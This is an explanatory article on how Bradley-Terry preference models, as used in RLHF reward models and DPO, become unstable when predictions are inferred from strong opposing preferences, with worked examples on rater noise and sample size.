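# Why strong preferences make learned preference models fragile

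## What is a preference model, and how does it predict choices it has never seen?

A preference model is a statistical model that gives each option a number and uses the difference between two numbers to predict how often people will choose one option over the other. Psychologists and sports statisticians have used such models for decades. More recently, AI developers have used them to turn human judgements about a chatbot's answers into scores that a computer can optimize.

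In that role the model represents what people want, so it matters how stable its predictions are. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, argued that they can be very unstable when the preferences behind them are strong. Their argument rests on the arithmetic these models use to predict new choices from the ones people have already made.

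### Why developers collect comparisons

A developer who wants a language model to give better answers has no formula for "better", so they have to ask people. They can ask people to grade each answer, say from 1 to 5, and train on the grades. More commonly, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made an early and influential case for the second way, using robots and video games. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each clip a second or two long, and asked which behaviour they preferred. They had found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less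 than an hour.

They also ran a version without people, in which the learning program received either exact scores or comparisons derived from those scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size from clip to clip. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. So comparisons can help even when the scores are exact, though not on every task.

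Some researchers still use ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that there was little evidence that either ratings or comparisons worked better, because no public dataset had both for the same answers. They collected the missing kind of judgement for one dataset and proposed combining the two. Convenience is therefore a large part of why comparisons dominate.

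The chosen answer is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. The training data also usually omit how much better it was. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better". But as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they then reduce the rating to a plain A or B before training, so a slight preference for A is recorded the same way as a strong one.

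### Reward models and DPO

Developers use the comparisons in two main ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. Developers usually build it by adding a small final layer to a language model. The network scores both answers in each recorded pair, and training adjusts it so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

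The newer way is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which does without the separate network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: given any set of scores and the penalty for straying, one can write down the ideal chatbot as a formula. They turned the formula round, so that it gives the score of an answer in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities:

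score = β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer can therefore replace the scores with the chatbot's probabilities and train directly on the comparisons. The chatbot then serves as its own reward model. The formula that links scores to choices is unchanged, so anything that follows from it alone applies to DPO as much as to a separate reward model.

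### Scores, probabilities and odds

Call the things people compare options, and write p_ij for the preference probability, the probability that people choose option i over option j. If p_ij is 0.7, about 70 of 100 judgements should favour i. Each option has a score, s_i for option i. The link function, g, turns a difference between scores into a preference probability:

p_ij = g(s_i − s_j)

Xu and Kankanhalli ask only a few things of g. It must rise as the difference grows, approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and have no jumps or kinks. It must also be symmetrical, so that the chance of choosing i over j and the chance of choosing j over i sum to 1. Many curves qualify. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve:

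p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model in 1929 for chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*), and it became known as the Bradley-Terry model. It is still the usual choice for reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The Plackett-Luce model extends it to rankings of several options.

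Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88, and a lead of five gives 0.993. Because only the lead matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, just as a chess federation could add 100 points to every player's rating without changing anyone's chances. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

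The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds. The odds of i over j are p_ij / (1 − p_ij), so a probability of 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, also called the logit. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds are exactly the difference between the scores:

ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = s_i − s_j

The data record only which answer each rater chose, so developers estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If ten people compare two answers and seven choose i, a probability of 0.7 fits that record best, which puts i ahead by ln(7/3), or 0.85 points. With many overlapping pairs, one set of scores has to fit all of them, so the result is a compromise. In practice, the training program assigns each comparison a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model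 gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two.

### Two known preferences fix a third

Suppose people have compared option i with option k, and option k with option j, but never i with j. Option k is then the shared option. The gap between i and j is the gap from i to k plus the gap from k to j:

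s_i − s_j = (s_i − s_k) + (s_k − s_j)

Since each gap is a log-odds, log-odds add along the chain:

logit p_ij = logit p_ik + logit p_kj

Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so one can multiply them directly. Say that i, k and j are three answers to a question about a tax form. People choose i over k with probability 0.7 and k over j with probability 0.6. The odds are 2.33 and 1.5, and their product, 3.5, corresponds to a probability of 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. The model therefore predicts that about 78 people in 100 would choose i over j, although nobody has compared the two.

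That seems about right. If i is better than k, and k is somewhat better than j, then i ought to beat j more often than it beats k. The prediction is also stable. Had the first probability been 0.71 instead of 0.70, the prediction would have been 0.786 instead of 0.778, a smaller movement than the one that caused it. (The ratio between the two movements is the amplification factor, here about 0.8.)

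Other link functions have a chain rule of their own. Xu and Kankanhalli write the general version as

p_ij = g(g⁻¹(p_ik) + g⁻¹(p_kj))

where g⁻¹ runs the link function backwards, from a probability to a score difference. What singles out the Bradley-Terry model is that its rule takes the form of multiplying odds. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that one can go the other way, start from the demand that odds multiply along a chain, and arrive at the Bradley-Terry model. The rule and the model amount to the same thing.

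### What the shortcut buys, and what it assumes

Without a model, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n options needs its own probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that with scores, n − 1 numbers are enough, since one score can be set to zero without changing the predictions. For ten options, that means 9 numbers instead of 45. For a thousand, it means 999 instead of 499,500, and no developer is going to pay for half a million separate sets of comparisons.

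A language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, so a reward model computes each answer's score from its text instead of storing a score for every answer. It can therefore score an answer that nobody has compared with anything, to a prompt that nobody has used before. The chain rule still holds exactly for the model's predictions about any three answers to the same prompt, because the network gives each answer a single number and the probabilities come from the differences between those numbers. People's actual choices need not follow the rule.

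People's choices may depart from the model in more than one way. The simplest is a cycle. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so no list of scores can reproduce the pattern. Suppose people choose i over j, j over k, and k over i, each with probability 0.6. The odds for each choice are 1.5, and multiplying the three together gives about 3.4. But the model's log-odds are differences in score, which add up to zero around a loop, so the product must be exactly 1. The best the model can do is give all three options the same score and predict one half for every pair, which loses the pattern. Real judgements could plausibly form a cycle if raters attend to accuracy when they compare one pair of answers and to brevity or tone when they compare the next.

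The Bradley-Terry model also restricts preferences that contain no cycle. People who choose i over k with probability 0.7, and k over j with probability 0.6, might choose i over j with probability 0.72 or 0.9. Either would fit a ranking of i, then k, then j, but the model allows only 0.78 because it assumes that every option sits on a single scale where distances add up. It makes the same assumption when the judgements come from many people who disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the model a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems fair, and the approximation is often sensible for probabilities in the middle of the range.

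A preference probability near one half, as in the tax-form example, is a close preference, meaning that people split almost evenly. A probability near 0 or 1 is a strong preference, which Xu and Kankanhalli call "dominant", meaning that almost everybody chooses the same way. Strength in this sense measures how much people agree, which is separate from how much they care. Nearly every rater will pick the answer without the spelling mistake, though few will care much about it, while a question that splits raters evenly may be one that both halves care about deeply.

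The chain rule also applies when the shared option, k, is a very bad answer that loses to almost anything. Suppose people choose i over k with probability 0.99 and j over k with probability 0.98. The odds of i over k are 99 to 1 and the odds of k over j are 1 to 49. Their product is about 2, so the model predicts 0.67 for i over j. Two near-certain preferences have produced a moderate prediction about a pair that nobody compared. But the 0.99 might as easily have come out as 0.98 or 0.999, and the model would then have predicted 0.50 or 0.95.

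## Why can a tiny change in a near-certain preference overturn a prediction about a close one?

In the example of the very bad answer, k, lowering the probability that people choose i over k from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers the predicted probability that they choose i over j from 0.67 to 0.40. The model now predicts that most people will choose j, although nobody compared i with j and people still reject k almost every time.

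The link function is steep in the middle, where a small lead in score clearly affects what people choose, and almost flat at both ends, where one option is so far ahead that a longer lead changes little. A near-certain preference lies on a flat part, so a small change in its probability corresponds to a large change in score. If the predicted pair lies on the steep part, that change in score produces a large change in its probability.

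### From a probability to a score and back

Suppose that p_ik rises by 0.01 while p_kj stays the same. If p_ik rises from 0.50 to 0.51, i's score lead over k grows by only 0.04 points. If it rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the lead grows by 0.70 points, more than 17 times as much.

The gap between k and j has not changed, so the gap between i and j grows by the full 0.70 points. The model then turns that gap into a probability. If i and j were level before, the prediction moves from 0.50 to 0.67. A one-percentage-point change in the near-certain preference therefore moves the prediction by 17 percentage points.

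For any link function g, the size of this effect is a ratio of two slopes. Writing g′ for the slope of the curve, Xu and Kankanhalli derive it by differentiating the chain rule, which they call Lemma 1:

amplification factor = g′(s_i − s_j) / g′(s_i − s_k)

The bottom of the fraction converts the change in p_ik into points, and the top converts the points into a change in p_ij. On the logistic curve, the slope at any probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at one half and 0.0099 at 0.99. In the Bradley-Terry model the formula therefore becomes

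amplification factor = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik))

The paper gives an equivalent expression in terms of the two known preferences:

amplification factor = p_kj(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik + p_kj − 2p_ik·p_kj − 1)²

The first version is easier to read because it contains only the prediction and the preference that changes. Since p(1 − p) is largest at one half and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, the factor exceeds 1 exactly when the prediction is closer to one half than the preference that changes. The factor was below 1 in the tax-form example because the prediction was further from one half than the preference.

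For a given p_ik, the factor is largest when the prediction is exactly one half. The top of the fraction is then 0.25, and the maximum is

1 / (4p_ik(1 − p_ik))

The maximum is 1.2 when p_ik is 0.7, 2.8 at 0.9, 25 at 0.99 and 250 at 0.999. Near certainty, adding another 9 to the decimal expansion of p_ik multiplies the maximum by about ten.

Xu and Kankanhalli call a prediction M-sensitive to a preference when the absolute value of the amplification factor is greater than M. For example, when p_ik is 0.99 and p_kj is 0.02, the factor is 22.4, so the prediction is 20-sensitive to p_ik but not 25-sensitive. They focus on M above 1, where the prediction changes faster than the preference.

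### Why the factor has no upper limit

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, is that for any M, however large, there are preferences strong enough to make the prediction M-sensitive. The theorem is meant to cover every link function that satisfies the conditions described earlier, not only the logistic curve.

The proof treats the two slopes separately. A link function rises only from 0 to 1 over an infinite range of score differences, so it must flatten out. As p_ik approaches 1, the slope in the denominator approaches zero, which makes the fraction large unless the slope in the numerator also shrinks.

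To prevent this, Xu and Kankanhalli choose p_kj so that j beats k by almost as much as i does. Because the link function is symmetric, i and j have the same score when p_kj equals 1 − p_ik. They choose a slightly higher value, which keeps the scores of i and j a small fixed distance apart. The slope at that distance stays the same however far both answers move from k. Dividing it by the ever smaller slope at the distance between i and k gives a factor as large as one likes.

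Counting judgements shows the same effect in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people choose k over i in only one judgement in 10,000, and k over j just as rarely. The predicted probability of choosing i over j is then 0.50. If people chose k over i in only one judgement in 20,000, the odds of i over k would double, so the odds of i over j would also double and the prediction would rise to 0.67. The preference would have changed by 0.00005 and the prediction by 0.17, over 3,000 times as much. If both rates had started at one in a million, halving the first would have changed the prediction by the same amount, even though the change in the preference would have been a hundred times smaller.

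The theorem is worded slightly more strongly than its proof supports. As worded, a single value of p_kj works for every p_ik from some threshold up to 1, but the proof shows only that each p_ik has a p_kj that works. This makes no difference to the Bradley-Terry model, because a single value is enough with the logistic curve. If p_kj stays fixed, the factor rises towards (1 − p_kj)/p_kj as p_ik approaches 1, so any p_kj below 1/(M + 1) works. With a curve that flattens very slowly, such as the cumulative curve of the Cauchy distribution, the factor eventually falls back towards 1, and no single p_kj works for large M.

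The step about flattening also has a gap. The paper's conditions do not quite force the slope to approach zero, because a smooth curve could keep rising in ever narrower, steep steps. Nobody is likely to use such a link function. Even on that curve, the slope between steps would get arbitrarily close to zero, so the factor would still have no upper limit. However, the claim that every sufficiently strong preference has the effect would be false.

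### Two models that agree on the training data

Xu and Kankanhalli illustrate the effect with a dataset in which i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02. Two models trained on it learn slightly different probabilities, because training is partly random and developers may choose different settings. One model learns 0.9801 for i over k and the other 0.9999, each about 1% away from the value in the data. Both learn 0.02 for k over j.

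The table shows what each model then predicts for i over j, with the dataset's own values in the middle row. A reversal here is a judgement that favours k over i, against the usual choice.

| Probability of i over k | Reversals per 10,000 judgements | Odds of i over k | Predicted probability of i over j | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 199 | 49 | 0.50 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 0.67 | 22.4 |
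| 0.9999 | 1 | 9,999 | 0.995 | 48.5 |

The first model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer i or j, while the second predicts that they will almost certainly prefer i. Yet both models rank i and j above k, so a developer who checked only how often each model ranked the more popular answer higher in the training pairs would find no difference between them.

The paper gives 0.96 for the last prediction and 0.95 when it returns to the same case, but both figures are too low. The odds of k over j are 2 to 98, so the odds of i over j are 9,999 × 2/98, or about 204 to 1, which is a probability of 0.995. Xu and Kankanhalli's ICLR slides have the correct figure, 0.9951. The models therefore disagree slightly more than the paper's figures indicate.

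The two models are equally far from 0.99, but going down to 0.9801 lowers the prediction by 0.17, while going up to 0.9999 raises it by 0.33. The effects differ because the amplification factor is only the slope at one point, and that slope keeps rising as p_ik does. The reversals also change by different proportions. The step down roughly doubles them, from 100 to 199 in 10,000, while the step up cuts them from 100 to 1. Whether these count as equally small changes is debatable, since in log-odds the step up is more than six times the step down and neither is amplified.

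A large factor can also be harmless in one direction. At p_ik = 0.9999 the factor is 48.5, but p_ik can rise by at most 0.0001, which would add less than 0.005 to the prediction. A fall of 0.01 from the same point would lower the prediction from 0.995 to 0.67.

The example does not depend on faulty training. Xu and Kankanhalli point out that the probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801 for i over k could come from two different datasets. Models that fitted their own data perfectly would then disagree just as much about i and j. The datasets might differ because of a slightly different group of raters or a few careless judgements.

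### Strong preferences can dominate or cancel

Not every prediction built on a strong preference is fragile. Suppose that people choose i over k with probability 0.99 and are evenly split between k and j. Since k and j have the same score, the model predicts 0.99 for i over j. If the even split shifts to 60–40 in favour of k, the prediction rises only to 0.993, so changes in the close preference have little effect. If the split stays even, any change in the strong preference changes the prediction by the same amount.

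Two strong preferences that point the same way make the prediction steadier still. If i nearly always beats k and k nearly always beats j, then i is so far ahead of j that a small change in either preference barely affects the prediction.

A prediction about a close preference is fragile when it depends on two strong preferences that point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. If p_ik is 0.99, i leads k by 4.6 points, and if p_kj is 0.02, j leads k by 3.9 points. The prediction for i against j depends on the difference between these leads, which is only 0.7 points, so a modest error in either lead can be as large as the difference itself.

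| | i over k | k over j | Predicted i over j | Factor for a change in i over k | Factor for a change in k over j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moderate preferences | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A strong one and an even one | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Two strong ones, same direction | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two strong ones, opposite directions | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 22 | 11 |

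Only the last row has a factor above 1. According to a bracketed note in the slides, p_kj has to be close to 0 or 1 as well as p_ik. The paper's summary of Theorem 1 mentions only p_ik, which could suggest that a single strong preference is enough. For a factor above 2, p_ik has to be above 0.85 and p_kj below one third. For a factor above 10, p_ik has to be above 0.974 and p_kj below 0.091. The mirror image also works, with p_ik near 0 and p_kj near 1. Even within these ranges, the factor is this large only if the two preferences come close enough to cancelling.

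This pattern arises when people compare two good answers (i and j) with the same bad one (k), or two ordinary answers with the same excellent one. In both cases people agree strongly on whether k is better or worse than the other two, and the model has to infer a close preference between i and j from those two lopsided comparisons.

Some evaluations of language models deliberately use a similar arrangement. To save money, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single reference model, called the anchor, which is therefore the shared option for every pair of models. Another language model judges whose answers are better. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 anchors on one version of Arena-Hard. The best and worst models made poor anchors, and a poor anchor could make the benchmark's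 ranking agree much less with people's. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' explanation is that when the anchor beats nearly everything, its wins give little information about which of the losing options is better. They did not measure amplification factors, so their result does not test Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem. It does show that people building real systems compare options through an extreme shared option, and that this can make the rankings worse.

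A change only in people's opinion of the shared option, k, does not affect the prediction for i over j. Suppose raters come to dislike k more, so that i beats it with probability 0.995 instead of 0.99, and j beats it with probability 0.99 instead of 0.98. Both odds roughly double, and the prediction for i over j stays at 0.67, because k's score has fallen while the scores of i and j have not changed. The amplification factor applies when p_ik changes and p_kj does not, which can happen when careless judgements affect only one pair or when training shifts only the score of i.

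### How much of the range is sensitive

Xu and Kankanhalli also ask how many combinations of preferences are affected. They draw a square with p_ik along one side and p_kj along the other, so each point is one possible pair of preferences. The M-sensitive region is the set of points where the factor exceeds M. In the Bradley-Terry model, this region is two curved patches in opposite corners, one where p_ik is near 1 and p_kj is near 0, and one where the reverse is true.

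The boundary of the first patch is easiest to follow for a fixed p_kj. If p_kj is below 1/(M + 1), the prediction is M-sensitive whenever p_ik is above

γ₀ = 1 − (√((1/p_kj − 1)/M) − 1) / (1/p_kj − 2)

When p_kj is 0.02 and M is 20, the threshold is 0.988. In the example dataset, p_ik is 0.99, just inside the region.

Adding up both patches gives the total area, which the paper states as Proposition 1:

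area = ½ ln((M − 1)/(M + 1)) + (1/(2√M)) ln((√M + 1)/(√M − 1))

The square has an area of 1, so a region's area is also its share of the square. The factor exceeds 1 in about 35% of the square, 2 in 7.4%, 5 in 1.2% and 10 in 0.3%. For large M, the area where the factor exceeds M is roughly 1/(3M²), so doubling M cuts it to about a quarter. Xu and Kankanhalli say that these regions are not negligible even for fairly large M, though that may seem an overstatement when the share is 0.3%.

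But the area is a poor guide to how often predictions are this sensitive. It would equal that frequency only if every combination of p_ik and p_kj were equally likely, and there are two reasons to doubt that.

First, real probabilities may cluster near 0 and 1, where small changes can most affect other predictions. Xu and Kankanhalli show how easily this could happen by supposing that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the variance of the scores is 1 or less, preference probabilities are most concentrated around one half. Above that, they form two peaks, which move towards 0 and 1 as the variance grows. With a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 points), about one preference in ten is above 0.99 or below 0.01. Measurement is needed to tell how common such preferences are in actual datasets.

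The second reason is that p_ik and p_kj are not independent, because both involve k. A very bad k makes p_ik high and p_kj low, which puts the pair near one of the sensitive corners. A very good k does the opposite and puts the pair near the other. Combinations of one high and one low probability are therefore more common than you would expect from their area in the square.

Drawing the scores of i, j and k independently from the same distribution shows how much this matters. The factor exceeds 1 whenever i is closer in score to j than to k. Since j and k are equally likely to be the closer one, this happens half the time, compared with 35% of the square. The difference is proportionally much greater for large factors. If the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, the factor exceeds 10 in between 4% and 13% of cases, compared with 0.3% of the square.

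The bell curve is only an illustration, and developers do not pick their comparisons at random. If they mostly ask people to compare answers of similar quality, few chains will contain two strong preferences that cancel. If they mostly pair good answers with obviously bad ones, the sensitive corners could contain a large share of the model's predictions about good answers.

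## Is the instability real when scores are fitted to a limited number of judgements?

The amplification factor compares changes in probability, and one can object that the whole effect comes from this choice of units. Log-odds add along a chain in the Bradley-Terry model, so changing either known gap by one point changes the predicted gap by one point. The amplification factor on the log-odds scale is therefore always 1, however strong the preferences are.

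Seen this way, the two models in Xu and Kankanhalli's example differ widely on how strongly i is preferred to k. The model that learned a probability of 0.9801 gives i a lead of 3.9 points, and the one that learned 0.9999 gives it a lead of 9.2. Even moving from the dataset's own 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the odds by 101. A large change in this preference therefore produced a large change in another, and the first change looks small only when expressed as a percentage.

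The objection's arithmetic is correct, but whether it removes the problem depends on what disturbs the scores in practice. Suppose i and j have equal scores, each beats k with probability 0.99, and something shifts i's score by 0.1 points. Then p_ik changes by about 0.001, and the predicted probability that i beats j changes by 0.025. The amplification factor is 25, but few people would worry about a prediction of 0.525 instead of 0.50. If every error were about the same size in points for strong and close preferences, the instability would not matter in practice. But some common errors are about the same size in probability, which makes them very large in points when the preference is strong.

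### Mistakes in the record

Raters sometimes misread an answer or press the wrong button. If they do so in 1% of judgements, whichever answers they are comparing, a true probability p appears in the data as 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), so 0.9999 appears as 0.990 and 0.99 appears as 0.980.

Suppose the true probability is 0.9999 that i beats k and 0.99 that j beats k. The model would predict that i beats j with probability 0.99 from the true values, but 0.66 from the recorded ones. Each recorded preference is only about 0.01 too low, yet the prediction falls by 0.33. If raters had compared i with j directly and made mistakes at the same rate, the recorded preference would be 0.98 instead of 0.99.

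The mistakes cut i's lead over k from 9.2 points to 4.6, and j's lead over k from 4.6 to 3.9. With a 1% error rate, no recorded preference can settle above 0.99 in the long run, so no lead can settle above 4.6 points, and all answers far better than k end up looking about equally good. Collecting more judgements doesn't help, because the error rate stays the same. A 1% minority of raters who sincerely prefer k would have nearly the same effect as the mistakes.

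Careless judgements do less harm to a ranking. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated the comparisons teachers make when they mark essays by picking the better of two. At a moderate level of noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices barely made the ranking worse.

This is compatible with the example above. Random choices pull every probability towards one half but don't change the order. If coin tosses replaced 30% of the judgements, i would beat k with probability 0.850 and j would beat k with probability 0.843. Enough judgements would still show that i is the better answer. But the model would predict that i beats j with probability 0.51, when the true values imply 0.99. Random choices are therefore much less of a problem for a developer who wants only the order than for one who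 relies on the predicted probabilities.

### How much a judgement tells you about a score

Even if nobody makes a mistake, a limited number of judgements leaves the scores uncertain. If i beats k with probability p, the share of n judgements that i wins will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. To turn this into points, one divides by the slope of the logistic curve, which is p(1 − p):

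standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information that one judgement carries about the score gap. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, write the same quantity in terms of the scores, which shows that it shrinks as the gap widens. With a lead of 4 points, i would beat k about 98 times in 100, and with a lead of 6, more than 99 times, so the two leads are hard to tell apart.

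Strong preferences are easier to measure precisely, which offsets part of the amplification. After 100 judgements, the standard error in probability is 0.05 for an even pair but only 0.01 for a preference of 0.99. The amplification factor at 0.99 can be as high as 25, but it multiplies an error a fifth as large, so the resulting error in the prediction is about five times that for an even pair. Chance errors therefore grow by the square root of the maximum amplification factor, which is less than Xu and Kankanhalli's figures might suggest but more than the log-odds objection implies.

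The maximum factor also reflects how many judgements are needed to estimate a score gap. At a preference probability of 0.99, it takes about 25 judgements to learn as much about the gap as one judgement of an even pair provides. At 0.999, it takes 250.

### A hundred judgements on each side

Suppose i and j are equally good answers that each beat a bad answer, k, with probability 0.99, and raters compare each of them with k 100 times. The standard error of each answer's estimated score lead over k is about 1 point, so the standard error of the gap between i and j is about 1.4 points. A 95% interval for that gap extends 2.8 points in each direction, so the predicted probability of choosing i over j could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.94. If the raters had compared i with j directly 100 times, the interval would have been 0.40 to 0.60.

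To match those 100 direct comparisons, raters would have to compare each answer with k about 5,050 times, which makes 10,100 judgements in all. The requirement grows about tenfold with each further 9 in the probability:

| Probability that i, and likewise j, beats k | Lead over k in points | Judgements per side that match 100 direct ones | Chance that at least one side has no reversal in 100 judgements |
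|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 240 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 560 | 0.005% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 5,050 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 50,000 | 99% |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | 500,000 | 99.99% |

These intervals assume that errors follow a bell curve, which is crude when 100 judgements contain about one reversal. The actual predictions move in jumps. If j has beaten k in 98 of 100 judgements, the prediction is 0.50 when i has 98 wins and 0.67 when i has 99, the same two values as in the earlier example. A hundredth win takes the prediction to 1, so one rater's choice can turn a mild preference into complete certainty.

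A reversal has this much influence because, in maximum likelihood fitting, each judgement pushes the estimated lead up or down with a force equal to the probability the model gave the other outcome. If the model gives i a 0.99 chance of beating k, another win for i pushes its lead up with a force of 0.01, while a reversal pushes it down with a force of 0.99, so it takes 99 expected results to balance one reversal. When the model rates the pair as even, both outcomes push with a force of 0.5.

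The estimate of a strong preference therefore depends on the few judgements that go against it, and these are the judgements most likely to be mistakes. If i truly beats k with probability 0.9999 and raters make mistakes 1% of the time, about 99 of every 100 judgements recorded in favour of k are mistakes.

### When no finite score fits

If i wins all 100 of its comparisons with k, the best-fitting lead is infinite, because increasing the lead always makes the record more probable. This happens often in the example. Each answer has a 37% chance of winning all its comparisons, and at least one does so in about 60% of such datasets.

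In 46% of the datasets exactly one answer is undefeated, and the model predicts with certainty that people will choose it over the other, equally good answer. In another 13% both are undefeated, and the model makes no prediction because the scores of i and j are both infinite and their difference is undefined. About 18% of the datasets give a prediction between 0.40 and 0.60, compared with about 96% if there were 100 direct comparisons.

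Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and the mathematician Lester Ford in 1957 established when finite scores exist. However the options are divided into two groups, at least one option in each group must have beaten an option in the other. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) describes this as a strongly connected graph. If you draw an arrow from each winner to each option it has beaten, you must be able to follow the arrows from any option to any other.

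Ford's condition fails if any option, or any group of options, never loses to the rest. If raters compare fifty good answers with fifty bad ones and the bad ones never win, the fitted gap between the two groups' scores becomes infinite, however carefully the raters have compared the answers within each group. The gaps within each group can still be finite, so the model may still predict choices between two good answers well.

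Ford's condition is less of a concern for large datasets in which raters compare each option with several others. Bong and Rinaldo showed that if the comparisons carry enough information to link all the options, the chance that the condition fails is at most 2/√d, where d is the number of options, or 2% for 10,000 options. This result depends on which pairs raters compare as well as on how many judgements they make. A group of good answers linked only through a bad one is close to the worst case.

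In practice, training stops after a set number of steps, so the lead is finite and its size depends on when training stops. (Developers can also keep it finite with a prior or a penalty on large scores, as Fang and colleagues note.) In the simplest case, where each option has its own score and i never loses to k, doubling the length of training eventually adds about 0.7 points to i's lead. If j's lead stayed fixed, that would raise the predicted probability that i is preferred to j from 0.50 to 0.67, with no change in the data.

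This affects how realistic Xu and Kankanhalli's example is when both models learn from the same dataset. People in that dataset choose k 1% of the time, so the best-fitting lead is finite and a well-trained model should approach it. Learning a probability of 0.9801 instead of 0.99 raises the average training penalty on this pair only from 0.056 to 0.059, so a model whose training stops a little early could plausibly learn that value. Learning 0.9999 raises the penalty to 0.092, which is harder to explain by imprecise training.

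The difference could arise more easily if the two models were trained on separate datasets, which is the other explanation the paper offers. With about 100 judgements of i against k, a true preference of 0.99 will quite often produce 98 or 100 wins. Two models trained on such samples could easily differ as much as the ones in the example. With 10,000 judgements, the standard error falls to 0.001 and a recorded preference of 0.9801 would be ten standard errors from the truth, so the example is realistic only for small samples.

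For reward models, it is hard to say which of these applies. Developers often collect only one judgement per pair of answers, so within each pair, one answer has won every time. If each answer had a separate score, hardly any of the scores would be finite. A reward model usually avoids this because it computes scores from text, so a judgement about one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. The relevant n is then the number of judgements that bear on a given kind of comparison, which can't be counted directly. It may be thousands for a common fault, such as a refusal to answer, and only a few for a rare one.

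### What direct comparisons change

Most of the trouble goes away if raters also compare i with j. In the example, the 200 judgements against k together carry 0.495 units of information about the gap between i and j. A direct judgement of an even pair carries 0.25 units, so two direct judgements provide slightly more information than the 200 indirect ones, though either amount is very little evidence.

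Maximum likelihood weights evidence by the information it carries, so direct judgements soon dominate the estimate. Suppose again that j has beaten k in 98 of 100 judgements, and add 20 direct comparisons in which i and j win ten each. The table gives the model's prediction for i over j with and without these 20 comparisons.

| Times i beat k in 100 judgements | Without direct comparisons | With 20 direct comparisons, split evenly |
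|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.55 |

The direct comparisons also satisfy Ford's condition in the last row. Although k never beat i, it beat j, and j beat i, so a chain of wins now leads from k to i.

Experience with marking essays by comparison suggests the same. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 such datasets suggesting that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for a reliable scale. They also warn that scores can become unstable when the comparisons are sparse or poorly connected. Ten comparisons can be enough when they link an essay to several others of different quality. Comparing essays with a single hopeless one, even a hundred times, would show little except that the others are better.

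So the instability mainly affects the preferences that the model has to infer, which are the ones developers most need it for. Developers cannot pay to have every pair compared directly, but they can choose which pairs to compare, and theorists have studied how much that choice matters.

### How the data requirement grows with the range of scores

The information in a judgement falls roughly as exp(−lead), so the number of judgements needed to measure a lead directly grows exponentially with the lead. The same exponential appears in the theory of online learning from comparisons, where a program repeatedly picks two answers, receives a judgement and uses it to pick the next two. Theorists measure the program's performance by its regret, the total points it loses by offering answers worse than the best one.

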